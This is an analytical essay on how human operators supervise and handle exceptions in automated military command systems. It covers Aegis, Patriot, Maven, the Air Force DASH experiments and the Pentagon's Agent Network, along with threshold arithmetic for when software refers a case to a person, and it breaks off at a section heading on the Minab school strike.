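# The Human Operator as Exception Handler in Military Command Systems That Run at Machine Speed

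## What does it mean for an operator to be an exception handler?

In a growing number of military command systems, software sorts the sensor data, ranks the threats and proposes or carries out the routine response. A person watches and steps in when a case falls outside the routine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this job supervisory control, which means setting goals and limits for an automated system, watching it and intervening when needed. The term "exception handler" comes from programming, where it means the code that takes over when a program meets a condition its normal instructions do not cover.

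An invented example of an air defence watch shows how the work changes. One operator sits at a radar console on a coast. In an ordinary hour the radar picks up 30 aircraft. For each track (the system's running record of one detected object), the operator checks the reply from the aircraft's transponder, compares height and speed with the flight plans, labels the track friendly, civil, unknown or hostile, and decides what to do about it. Each track needs about a minute, so this work fills about half the hour. Late in the watch a light aircraft appears with a dead transponder, flying low at roughly the speed of a propeller-driven attack drone. The operator remembers that an airfield rang earlier about a medical flight with an electrical fault, rings back, and labels the track civil.

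Now software on the same console classifies and approves tracks itself. It settles 28 of the 30 and refers the other two to the operator because their data conflict. The crew has also authorised it to engage attack drones unless the operator presses a stop key within 15 seconds. The light aircraft fits the drone profile well, so the software does not list it as doubtful. It appears as another drone engagement with a countdown while the operator is reading about the two doubtful tracks.

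The operator of the automated watch is an exception handler, someone whose main work is to supervise the software and settle exceptions. An exception is a case that the software refers to a person, or that a person takes over, because it falls outside what the software is allowed to settle alone. The two conflicting tracks are exceptions, and the light aircraft becomes one if the operator notices it and presses the key. If nobody does, it is a missed exception, a case that needed human judgement but that the software treated as routine.

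At 30 tracks an hour, the software only saves some effort, and a cautious crew could leave it off. At 240 tracks an hour, checking by hand would take four hours of work for every hour on watch. Events then run at machine tempo, a pace set by software at which decisions arrive too quickly for a person to review each one, even if no single decision is urgent. A fast missile, by contrast, leaves little time for one decision. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect AI agents to raise the tempo further. When agents delegate tasks to one another, activity increases and speeds up, and less time passes between a failure and its effect on the picture commanders work from.

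### Supervisory control and its levels

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer, trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the problem of delayed communication in spaceflight. A controller on the ground who steers a distant craft sees the result of each command minutes or hours later, which makes steering in real time close to impossible. Sheridan suggested that people on the ground set the goals and the systems on board handle the moment-to-moment work.

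Researchers still describe the division of work between operator and computer with a scale that comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of submersibles and their mechanical arms, including arms that could do part of a task on their own. Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it does everything and ignores the operator. As the levels rise between these two, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts with permission, and then acts without it.

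The operator still does more than watch. Hawley and colleagues list five functions that, on Sheridan's account, operators keep across very different systems: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. In the automated watch, the teaching step put the light aircraft in danger. Hours earlier, somebody entered the speed and height that the system would treat as a drone's, and somebody set the countdown to 15 seconds. By the time the countdown started, most of the human decision about that aircraft had already been made, and the person who made it may have been off shift.

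A single number is too coarse to describe the automation of a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it, and each stage can have its own level. Suppose the crew of the automated watch withdraws the software's permission to fire and requires a key press before every launch. The last stage is now manual, but the radar still collects the data, and the software still classifies the light aircraft as a drone and recommends the engagement. A visitor who saw the operator's finger on the key would call this a manual system, and it might count as manual under the regulations too.

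The opposite arrangement is also possible. An operator could identify every track by hand and mark the hostile ones, and the weapon could then choose the interceptor and the launch time. Firing would be automatic, but a person who had looked at the evidence would decide who gets shot at. The light aircraft would probably be safer facing this crew than the one with the key.

### Consent, exception and the loop

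Under management by consent, a system acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person stops it. The US Army's Patriot missile system can work either way. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*.

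Management by exception, which is easy to confuse with exception handling, describes what happens to a case if nobody objects. Exception handling describes which cases reach a person for a decision. Most working arrangements combine the two. The invented software, for example, needs consent for the two tracks it refers to a person and goes ahead on the rest.

Military writers more often speak of loops. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and a person out of the loop can do neither in time. Set against the 1978 scale, the vocabularies line up roughly like this:

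| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Gives no help (1), all the options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) | Nothing happens | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the operator approves | Nothing happens | Management by consent; in the loop |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | The action goes ahead | Management by exception; on the loop |
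| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The action is already over | Disputed; the operator can affect only what comes next |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the operator on request (8), if the computer so decides (9), or ignores the operator (10) | The action is already over | Out of the loop |

A ship can move between rows without changing any equipment. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, describes the Aegis combat system on Australia's Hobart-class destroyers. The crew programs Aegis in advance to fire, or to recommend firing, when a threat meets certain parameters. On one setting the system responds as programmed unless a watching human intervenes, while on another a human must physically act at certain decision points before the missile can leave the ship. The article adds that programming the system involves command decisions on both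 settings, which neither loop label reflects.

Writers also disagree about how to apply the labels. The Australian navy defines "on the loop" as the system performing every function while a human may still stop or modify the outcome. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use the phrase for a user who controls only the planning of the automation, and they count a user who can start or stop it as in the loop. An operator with a veto and a 15-second countdown is therefore on the loop under the Australian definition and arguably in the loop under theirs, so the phrase "on the loop" gives a reader little information about what the human can do.

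The column about doing nothing is a better guide, though inaction can do harm under either arrangement. If the operator freezes, a consent system won't fire at a real incoming missile, and a veto system will fire at a friendly aircraft that the software has mistaken for a threat. Which default is safer depends on how often the software is wrong and which mistake is worse, and both can change within a day.

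Time matters at least as much as the default. The intervention window is the time between when a person could notice a problem and when it is too late to stop the action. In the earlier example of a busy hour with 240 tracks, requiring consent for every track leaves the operator 15 seconds per approval. That equals the veto period in Patriot's automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues consider too short to sort out false radar targets or settle doubts about friend and foe. At that rate, consent gives the operator no more chance to investigate than a veto would. Cowen and Williams still prefer consent, except when almost no time remains, because it obliges the operator to stay engaged.

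What the operator can see also matters. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching cruise missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data with little filtering, and the other used a search algorithm to narrow the choices and presented them graphically. In preliminary trials, military users agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one did not show enough for them to understand the problem. Operators were in the loop with either display, but with the graphical one they approved a choice from a set without fully seeing how that set was produced. The operator facing the light aircraft has a worse version of this problem, because the screen shows "drone" and a countdown but not the airfield's telephone call.

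### Command by negation

Navies let subordinates act unless told otherwise well before they had software that could act. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces the practice to the period between the Second World War and the 1950s. Until then, a captain could follow most fights from the bridge. Radar and sonar brought in more information than anyone could combine there, so the US Navy set up a separate room, the Combat Information Centre, to assemble it. Aircraft and guided weapons then sped up engagements until no captain could stay available and informed around the clock, so captains began to delegate weapons decisions to warfare officers. The officer decides, in the captain's presence or on a shared communication circuit, and the captain speaks up only to change or forbid the decision.

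US doctrine calls this command by negation, and Australians usually call it command by veto. Under the US rule, the subordinate takes the required action without delay and keeps the superior informed. The delegation covers mostly defensive and procedural work, where seconds matter. According to the Australian article, the commander keeps the decision to launch land-attack missiles. An officer has more freedom to act as the ship's weapons come to higher readiness, and that freedom may also depend on whether the captain is in the operations room. The commander remains accountable however much is delegated.

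On paper this is level 6 with an officer in place of the computer, but the software first differs from a warfare officer in lacking shared understanding, which the Australian article treats as the condition for the whole practice. The captain and the warfare officer have trained on the same responses and know what they are for, so an officer who meets a case that the plan does not fit can stop and say so. Cummings and colleagues list "brittleness" and "literalism" among the problems of very high automation, which may cope badly with events its designers did not foresee. An officer who had taken the airfield's call would connect it with a slow aircraft and a dead transponder, but the software cannot take the call into account unless somebody built a way to enter it.

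An officer also tends to mention trouble before it becomes a crisis. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat that must hold its position while seaweed fouls its propeller. The automation raises the engine power to compensate, so a supervisor who looks only at the position sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit. A human helmsman would probably have complained about the propeller earlier. Cowen and Williams want automation to report how much it is compensating to keep things normal.

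The two cases also differ in scale. A captain listens to a few officers, who make decisions about as fast as the captain can follow. Software can open several engagements in the time an officer takes to announce one, so a veto that worked as a check on a colleague may catch only a fraction of what the program does. The captain can also change how an officer treats every similar case for the rest of the watch with one sentence, whereas stopping one countdown leaves the drone profile unchanged, and the software will apply the same rule to the next light aircraft.

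Trust in an officer also rests on months of watching that person work. Conventional software at least behaves much the same from one exercise to the next. AI agents may not, because they choose their own sources and tools and store memories between sessions. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent with stored memory is not quite the system that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has announced a change. The supervisor's expectations of what it will do next become outdated in the same way.

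## Which decisions have machines taken over, and which are left to people?

Computers have helped with air defence decisions since the late 1950s, when the United States began to run SAGE, a continent-wide network of radars and control centres. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how SAGE's computers combined reports from many radars into tracks and highlighted the defences within range that could make an intercept. Human operators then gave the order.

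In the systems that followed, a person usually still gives the order, but software decides much more beforehand, often by applying instructions that people wrote days or weeks earlier.

### Ship air defence

Aegis crews make many of their decisions before they sail, in the form of "doctrine statements". These are if-then rules that an operator enters at a console and the ship's computers apply to every track. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, lists the features a statement can refer to, including a track's position, height, course, speed and identity, how close it will pass, its reply to an identification signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example is "If a track is within 20 miles, below 200 feet, heading for the ship at more than 500 knots and sending no friendly reply, treat it as a hostile missile and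 engage it."

Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes some statements for those threats and others for general use. The statements also tell the radar which sectors deserve the most attention. A crew that sails into another region should update them, because the threats there differ. On Montgomery's account, the decisions then divide up like this:

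| Decision | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| What a threat looks like in this region | The crew, before deployment |
| What kind of object the radar has found | The software, using the track's features |
| Whether the object may be hostile | The software, using the crew's statements |
| How to hit it, and with which weapon | The software |
| Whether to fire | An officer under the US Navy's usual practice, although the software can do it |
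| Whether missiles can leave the launcher at all | Whoever controls the key to the Fire Inhibit Switch |

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a physical switch that disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. The Navy also writes a pause for human permission into the doctrine statements. But by the time an officer approves or refuses, the software has already classified the track as hostile, calculated how to hit it and selected the weapon.

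Combat systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for keeping the human step. They regard the decision to kill as the commanding officer's responsibility, and they do not trust the system enough to let it run without permission. Radar can show contacts that do not exist, or miss real ones, in turbulent air or near a cluttered coast. Operators also don't fully understand how the system's rules interact. Suppose one rule marks every fast, low, approaching track as hostile and another exempts anything in a civil air corridor. A crew that wrote the two rules weeks apart may not know which one applies when a track meets both conditions.

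Montgomery argues that relying on people to make up for a distrusted system becomes more dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster. The paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, and the ship has less than five seconds left when the general alarm sounds. The story illustrates how this peacetime setting could fail, but it isn't evidence of how often it would. Operators who distrust Aegis because they can't predict how their own rules will combine also have little reason to let it fire without permission.

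Work describes a compromise in both Aegis and Patriot. Both have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both let crews quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft share the airspace. Much then depends on which mode is active when a track appears, and the crew may have chosen it hours earlier.

### Targeting software

Palantir's Maven Smart System supports a slower decision, the choice of which targets to strike. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, May 2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The software identifies a possible target in the incoming data and moves it into what Stanley called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. A commander, who can consult military lawyers, then decides whether to strike. Stanley said that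 before Maven, people did this work across eight or nine systems and moved each detection along by hand.

Transferring cases by hand was mostly clerical work, but each transfer put the case in front of another person, who might have noticed that a building looked wrong or that an image was old. How many errors those people caught is unknown. If software now makes the transfers, these accidental checks no longer happen, and a commander who wants a check has to assign it to somebody.

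The software has also moved the bottleneck from gathering and analysing data to reviewing and approving targets. According to the retired general Michael Kurilla, US forces in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s could strike only as fast as they could gather and analyse data about possible targets. Kurilla later led US Central Command, which by his account built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours and was using it against Iran in 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though a large staff shares the work. Lyngaas reports that the growth in data created a need for more people to review and approve the targets.

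Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. This may well be accurate for the last step, but it doesn't cover the earlier choice of which detections reach a commander. Lyngaas notes that the law of war sets no explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that a commander or the commander's advisers must know where the intelligence came from. When Lyngaas wrote, nobody had established whether AI contributed to the strike that hit a school in Minab.

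### Battle management and the DASH experiments

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The US Air Force has mapped their job in a model that splits command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In 2025 it began testing software for those choices one at a time in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round in Las Vegas, software teams developed tools while battle managers tried them in simulated fights.

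The first round, in April 2025, covered what to do about an object on the map, such as whether to attack, rescue or resupply it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, describes how battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors about as often as people did. Because the battle managers worked unaided first, practice may explain part of the gain.

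DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for choosing weapons. An operator who receives a target has to find the best available means of destroying it, which may involve one aircraft to drop the bomb, another to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Six companies and one military team each built a tool that ranked the options. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told The War Zone that the software took about 8 seconds to produce 10 options, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

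Some of the 10 options were unusable. The software might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud, the general said. A person still had to check each option or finish it. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people overall, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and somebody would need time to find them.

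The official figures for DASH 2 don't fit together well. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster. He also reported a 30-fold increase in the number of solutions, which does not match 10 options against three. One battle manager put the unaided time at about 10 minutes. The 8 seconds is probably how long the software took to print a list, and the 16-fold gain may include more of the surrounding work. Judging how much faster the whole crew became would require a time that includes the human choice.

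In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, which combine the main weapon with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software took less than a minute and that 97% of its plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

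Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* adds details that make the gap harder to interpret. The 97% figure is for the best of six companies' tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores alongside it. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. All the participants worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew, and they forgot parts of the roughly 20-page briefing that the software retained in full.

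The Air Force ran the experiment, judged which plans were viable, and hopes to buy tools of this kind. Neither account reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Weather had spoiled options in DASH 2, but here it came in only through human organisers, who announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% figure is therefore little evidence of whether the software would have noticed the cloud.

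The comparison is also between software and people, whereas the Air Force wants people to approve the software's plans. Neither account reports how often a person under time pressure would catch the bad 3%, which is the number that matters for an exception handler. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and added that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

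The 2026 rounds have produced less data so far. In May the Air Force linked the three functions in one experiment, called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, the first tool recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the means of carrying them out, and the third adds the supporting forces. Different companies wrote the tools, and government software passed the data between them. A battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier could now finish five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that early trends matched the previous rounds (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026).

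Sochia's comparison has the same weakness as the first DASH round, because the team had a week of practice in between. Chaining the tools also adds a risk that no test of a single function could reveal. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three steps would be correct only 73% of the time. A person who sees only the final plan would have trouble telling where it went wrong.

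Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, and software that measured each trial as it ran. The article gives no figures for speed or viability.

Colonel Ohlund expects the operator's part to shrink further. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person in the loop as someone who helps to construct the decision. When a person is on the loop, the computer does all the recommending, prioritising and sequencing, and the person makes "some final decisions". That person may still approve every action, which the 1978 scale would place at level 5, in the loop. A crew can therefore move from in the loop to on the loop, in Ohlund's sense, and still approve every action, because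 the computer has taken over only the thinking that used to come before approval.

### What Agent Network would automate next

In the DASH and MASH experiments, software helped to answer tasks as they arrived. Agent Network, the Pentagon's June 2026 programme, would have software look for the tasks as well. It relies on agents, which Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes as AI programs that perform jobs for a user, such as running a scheduled search. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents constantly scan military data and are meant to give commanders options "within seconds".

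The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The work builds on what Palantir did earlier for Maven, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software that coordinates the agents. The intended uses include operational planning and "predictive targeting", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If selecting means choosing which target to attack, the commander still makes that choice. But software that reduces a continuous scan to a few options also selects, because it determines which developments the commander sees. The commander can reject any option on the screen but has no easy way to learn what the agents passed over. In the invented air defence watch, Agent Network would automate the step at which an operator glances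 at an unremarkable track and decides to telephone the airfield.

The department also promises rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues doubt that existing methods can deliver it for agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers assume they can specify what information a system will receive, but an agent picks its own sources while it works. The researchers think testers could still support narrower promises, such as one about performance within a tightly bounded mission. They did not assess whether people can supervise such agents effectively, which would require experiments with human subjects, and they warn against assuming that a system is overseen just because an operator is present.

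### The human work that remains

People set the system's rules and thresholds beforehand, watch it run, settle exceptions, and review the results afterwards.

Much of the judgement now goes into the first kind. In the invented air defence watch, the software settled 28 of 30 tracks. At the same rate in a busy hour with 240 tracks, the thresholds would settle 224 and the operator 16. The shift is smaller than these counts suggest, because most of the 224 are airliners that any operator would label the same way. Judgement is needed for cases near the edge of a rule, and whoever set the drone profile made that judgement once for all such cases, without seeing any of them.

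In DASH 3, for example, the company whose tool reached 97% had first standardised all the data in the briefing, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form its algorithm could use. The briefing included the commander's intent, the general guidance on what a commander wants to achieve. Turning that guidance into something a program can rank plans against requires interpretation, and the vendor's engineers appear to have done it before timing began. An Aegis crew writes the rules it will operate under, but when a contractor prepares the rules, an operator may not know that a choice was made, let alone who made it.

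Senior officials also set rules, though they are less directly involved. Work explains that US policy requires senior leaders to approve novel uses of autonomy, but does not require a person in or on the loop for every weapon. People also have to compile the library of approved targets that an autonomous weapon carries, because the weapon will not attack an object that is not in its library.

People still monitor the systems throughout, at consoles on an Aegis ship and at planning screens in Las Vegas. In MASH, the laboratory gave operators a single interface that stayed the same whichever company's software was running, which may make monitoring harder. This spares crews from learning several layouts, but it also makes programs with different weaknesses look alike, so a battle manager who has learned where one vendor's tool tends to fail may not notice that another has replaced it.

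Handling an exception can mean refusing a launch, rejecting the infrared weapon because of the cloud, or supplying the missing fifth of an "80% solution". An officer refusing a launch needs a reason within seconds, while a planner completing a course of action must understand the problem well enough to see what is missing. The DASH 3 participants, who managed 48% on unfamiliar problems, might have struggled to correct a plan for the same reasons they struggled to write one.

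Review is the work most likely to uncover a missed exception. At MASH, operators reported faults to developers sitting directly behind them, who changed the tools within days. A ship at sea or a command at war has no such arrangement by default. If the crew in the invented example shot down the light aircraft, a reviewer would have to compare the engagement record with the note of the airfield's call, recognise that the drone profile also fits small civil aircraft, and get the profile changed before the next watch.

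## How does the system decide what to refer to a person?

In the invented air defence watch, the system used settings entered beforehand to refer two tracks to the operator as doubtful and leave out the light aircraft. Designers mostly use three triggers for a referral: a fixed rule, low confidence, and disagreement between sources.

A fixed rule sends every case of a certain type to a person, however sure the software is. The type may be a protected site, such as a hospital on a no-strike list, or a class of target, such as anything with a crew aboard. US Navy crews use a fixed rule when they write a pause for human permission into their Aegis doctrine statements. An inspector can read the rule and check whether the software followed it. But the rule only works if the software recognises that a case belongs to the type, so a rule covering schools would miss a school that the database lists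 as a barracks.

Under the confidence trigger, the software scores its own answer, for example 97% for "drone", and refers any case below a threshold to the operator. The disagreement trigger compares sources. If a track's transponder reply matches an airliner but its speed and height match a missile, the software refers the track to the operator, even if either source alone would have been enough to identify it.

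None of these triggers would have stopped the countdown on the light aircraft. The crew had no rule about such aircraft, the drone label scored high, and without the airfield's call, the software had no disagreement to detect.

### The confidence rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a formula for the confidence threshold in machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Such a machine can output its best guess at a smudged letter, or reject the letter and leave it to a clerk.

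Let p be the probability that the software's best answer is right, E the cost of an error, and R the cost of a referral, including the operator's time. If the software acts, the expected cost is the chance of error times the cost of an error, (1 − p) × E. If it refers the case to somebody who will get it right, the cost is R. So it should refer when

(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E.

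Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100 and a referral a penalty of 5. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 5/100, or 95%. At 97% confidence, the average penalty for acting is 3, which is less than the 5 for a referral, so the software should go ahead. At 90% it is 10, so the case should go to a person.

The confidence threshold rises with the harm an error would do. If shooting down a medical flight has a weight of 10,000 on the same scale, the software should refer every case in which its confidence is below 99.95%. Few classifiers can justify that much confidence, so nearly every case goes to a person, as it would under a fixed rule. If the software only chooses which camera to point at a contact, an error might have a weight of 6, and the software should act whenever its confidence is above about 17%.

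Nobody in an operations room writes down how much worse an error involving a medical flight is than a referral, but any threshold implies a ratio. A crew that sets the threshold at 95% is treating an error as 20 times as bad as a referral. If it lowers the threshold to 90% to shorten the queue, it is treating an error as 10 times as bad. A commander could easily approve that setting but reject the 10-to-1 ratio if somebody stated it.

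The formula also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 95 in 100 of the cases that score 95% should turn out to be right. Engineers check calibration against past cases whose answers they know, so the check holds only while new cases resemble old ones. Suppose an enemy changes its drones, and cases that score 97% are now right only 80% of the time. Acting on one of them costs 20 on average, four times as much as a referral, but the software still acts because the rule uses the score, not the real error rate.

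### A shorter window makes referral dearer

So far the penalty for referral has been a constant 5. In combat it also includes the risk, with probability q, that the operator answers after the intervention window has closed.

What a late answer costs depends on the default. Under management by consent nothing happens, which costs 100 if the track really was hostile, so a referral costs 5 + q × p × 100. Under management by exception the shot goes ahead, which costs 100 if the track was not hostile, so a referral costs 5 + q × (1 − p) × 100. Setting each of these against the cost of firing at once, (1 − p) × 100, gives the confidence below which the software should still refer a track that it has labelled hostile:

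| Chance that the answer comes too late | Refer below, under consent | Refer below, under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 79% | 94% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 53% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, referral is no longer useful. The software should refer only tracks that are probably not hostile, and it should not propose shooting at those.

The consent column falls much faster than the veto column. For a track that scores 80%, asking a person for consent stops being worthwhile once the answer would be late about one time in five, while offering a veto remains worthwhile until the answer would be late three times in four. This is because an unanswered request for consent leaves the ship undefended, whereas an unanswered veto request leads to the same outcome as no referral. By this arithmetic, as a raid thickens, the crews that most want a person to approve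 each shot gain a reason to let the software fire without asking. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot fit this reasoning.

In the table, the window is fixed and both mistakes count as equally bad. A crew that fears shooting down a friendly aircraft more than being hit would keep referring cases to a person for longer. Crews can also lengthen the window, for instance by detecting threats further out or narrowing the class of targets the software may engage. In planned strikes on buildings, the attacker's schedule often sets the window.

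### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that the person always gets the referred case right. Learning to defer, a newer family of machine-learning methods, drops that assumption and also estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case.

Suppose two tracks both score 90% for "drone". One is a light aircraft near an airfield that the operator can telephone, and in such cases operators are right 99% of the time. The other is a faint radar return off a cluttered coast, where the operator has no information that the software lacks and is right 70% of the time. With the same penalties as before, acting on either track has an expected penalty of 10. Referring the light aircraft has an expected penalty of 6, made up of 1 for the operator's likely errors and 5 for the referral. For the faint return, the total is 30 plus 5, or 35. Under Chow's rule, both tracks would go to the operator,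 but under learning to defer, only the light aircraft would.

To build such a system, developers need past cases that record both the correct answer and what a person decided. Air defence crews have few of these, because real attacks are rare and the truth about a doubtful track may never be known. Exercises can fill the gap, but they record how rested people do on designed problems. Once the software stops referring faint returns to operators, it also stops collecting evidence of how well they judge them, so nobody learns whether a new crew or a better display has made people good at the job.

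When a radar return is too faint for either the software or a person to judge well, the best response may be to wait for another sweep before either one decides. The software can do this only if a designer has made waiting one of its options.

### Routing by the reviewer's load

An operator who is right 99% of the time on a quiet night may do far worse during an attack. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) builds a referral scheme around that change for cyber defence on a submarine. A fire control technician, who operates the boat's combat control system, would also watch a security display for a network of nearly 1,000 nodes. The display lists evidence of an intruder alongside notices about old printer firmware. Some alerts come from the way the system was installed and will never clear, so the technician learns to ignore the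 display.

The usual remedy is to refer the riskiest alerts, as judged by the software's confidence, but this assumes that the reviewer's capacity is constant. The proposed system would estimate the technician's load from data that the submarine already records, without body sensors. Any of these would count as high load: more than 15 contacts nearby, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, a transit at periscope depth or a torpedo in the water. The system would separately estimate exposure, the chance that an outside connection is letting in a real attack. During a routine communications window, load is low and exposure is high, so the system should refer more alerts. While the submarine evades a torpedo with its outside links closed, load is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait.

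The software would then do one of four things with each alert: handle it and keep a log, show the technician the riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a full review, or pass the case to a team ashore. A submerged boat that must stay silent cannot pass cases ashore, and this often happens when the crew is busiest.

Conklin and colleagues have not tested the scheme, which rests on the hypothesis that a submarine's circumstances predict how well its crew reviews alerts. They write that if the data don't support this, the scheme reduces to ordinary confidence routing. They also expect that a technician who sees fewer alerts under pressure may start approving whatever arrives. To counter this, they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and send some alerts for review regardless of score. The load estimate leaves out signals that an attacker might influence, such as how quickly the displays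 change, but an enemy with enough boats can still crowd a submarine with contacts. The exposure estimate would offset that only when the submarine's links are open.

### Most flags are false alarms

Even a good flag produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a flag catches 90% of the wrong ones but also marks 5% of the correct ones. It would refer about 509 recommendations to a person, and only 9 of those would be wrong.

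| | Wrong recommendations | Sound recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewer gets about 509 referrals, of which 9, or under 2%, are real errors. Reviewing all of them at two minutes each takes 17 hours. The tenth error is among the 9,491 recommendations that the system didn't refer, so nobody has a reason to open it.

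At the earlier costs, this flag isn't worth using. Its 509 referrals cost 5 each, or 2,545 in total, and prevent 9 errors that cost 100 each, or 900 in total. The flag is worth using only if an error costs more than about 283. A wrong strike on an occupied building costs more than that by any reasonable valuation, but a wrongly ranked supply convoy may not.

Raising the catch rate hardly helps the reviewer. If 10 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the system also flags 5% of the correct ones, catching all 10 errors would still send the reviewer about 510 cases. Cutting the false flag rate to 1% while catching nine of the errors would reduce the referrals to about 109, of which about 8% would be real errors. More accurate recommendations would make that share smaller. If only one of the 10,000 were wrong, a 5% false flag rate would still produce about 500 referrals, with at most one real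 error among them, and the reviewer would get almost no practice at recognising errors.

Real alarm systems often produce mostly false alarms. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which corporate security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and judged 83% to be false. In hospitals, studies estimate that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid.

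### Why confident errors escape

The 90% catch rate is an average over different kinds of error, and a flag may catch almost all of one kind and none of another. Suppose that 9 of the 10 wrong recommendations come from blurred images or conflicting reports, and one comes from a database entry that has been wrong for years. The flag catches the nine and misses the one. Then a war begins in a country whose entries nobody has updated, and old entries cause 6 errors in 10. The same flag, unchanged, now catches only 4 in 10, although it caught 90% in testing.

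The flag misses the outdated entry because it uses the same data and the same model as the recommendation. If the database lists a building as a barracks and the stored photograph dates from when it was one, the two match, so the software's confidence is high and the disagreement trigger is not activated. Adding sources helps only if they are independent. Ten reports that all trace back to one entry amount to one source, though they may look like ten confirmations on a screen.

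An independent source can also be useless if nobody connects it, as happened with the airfield's telephone call in the invented watch and, by most accounts, in Minab.

### The strike on the Minab school

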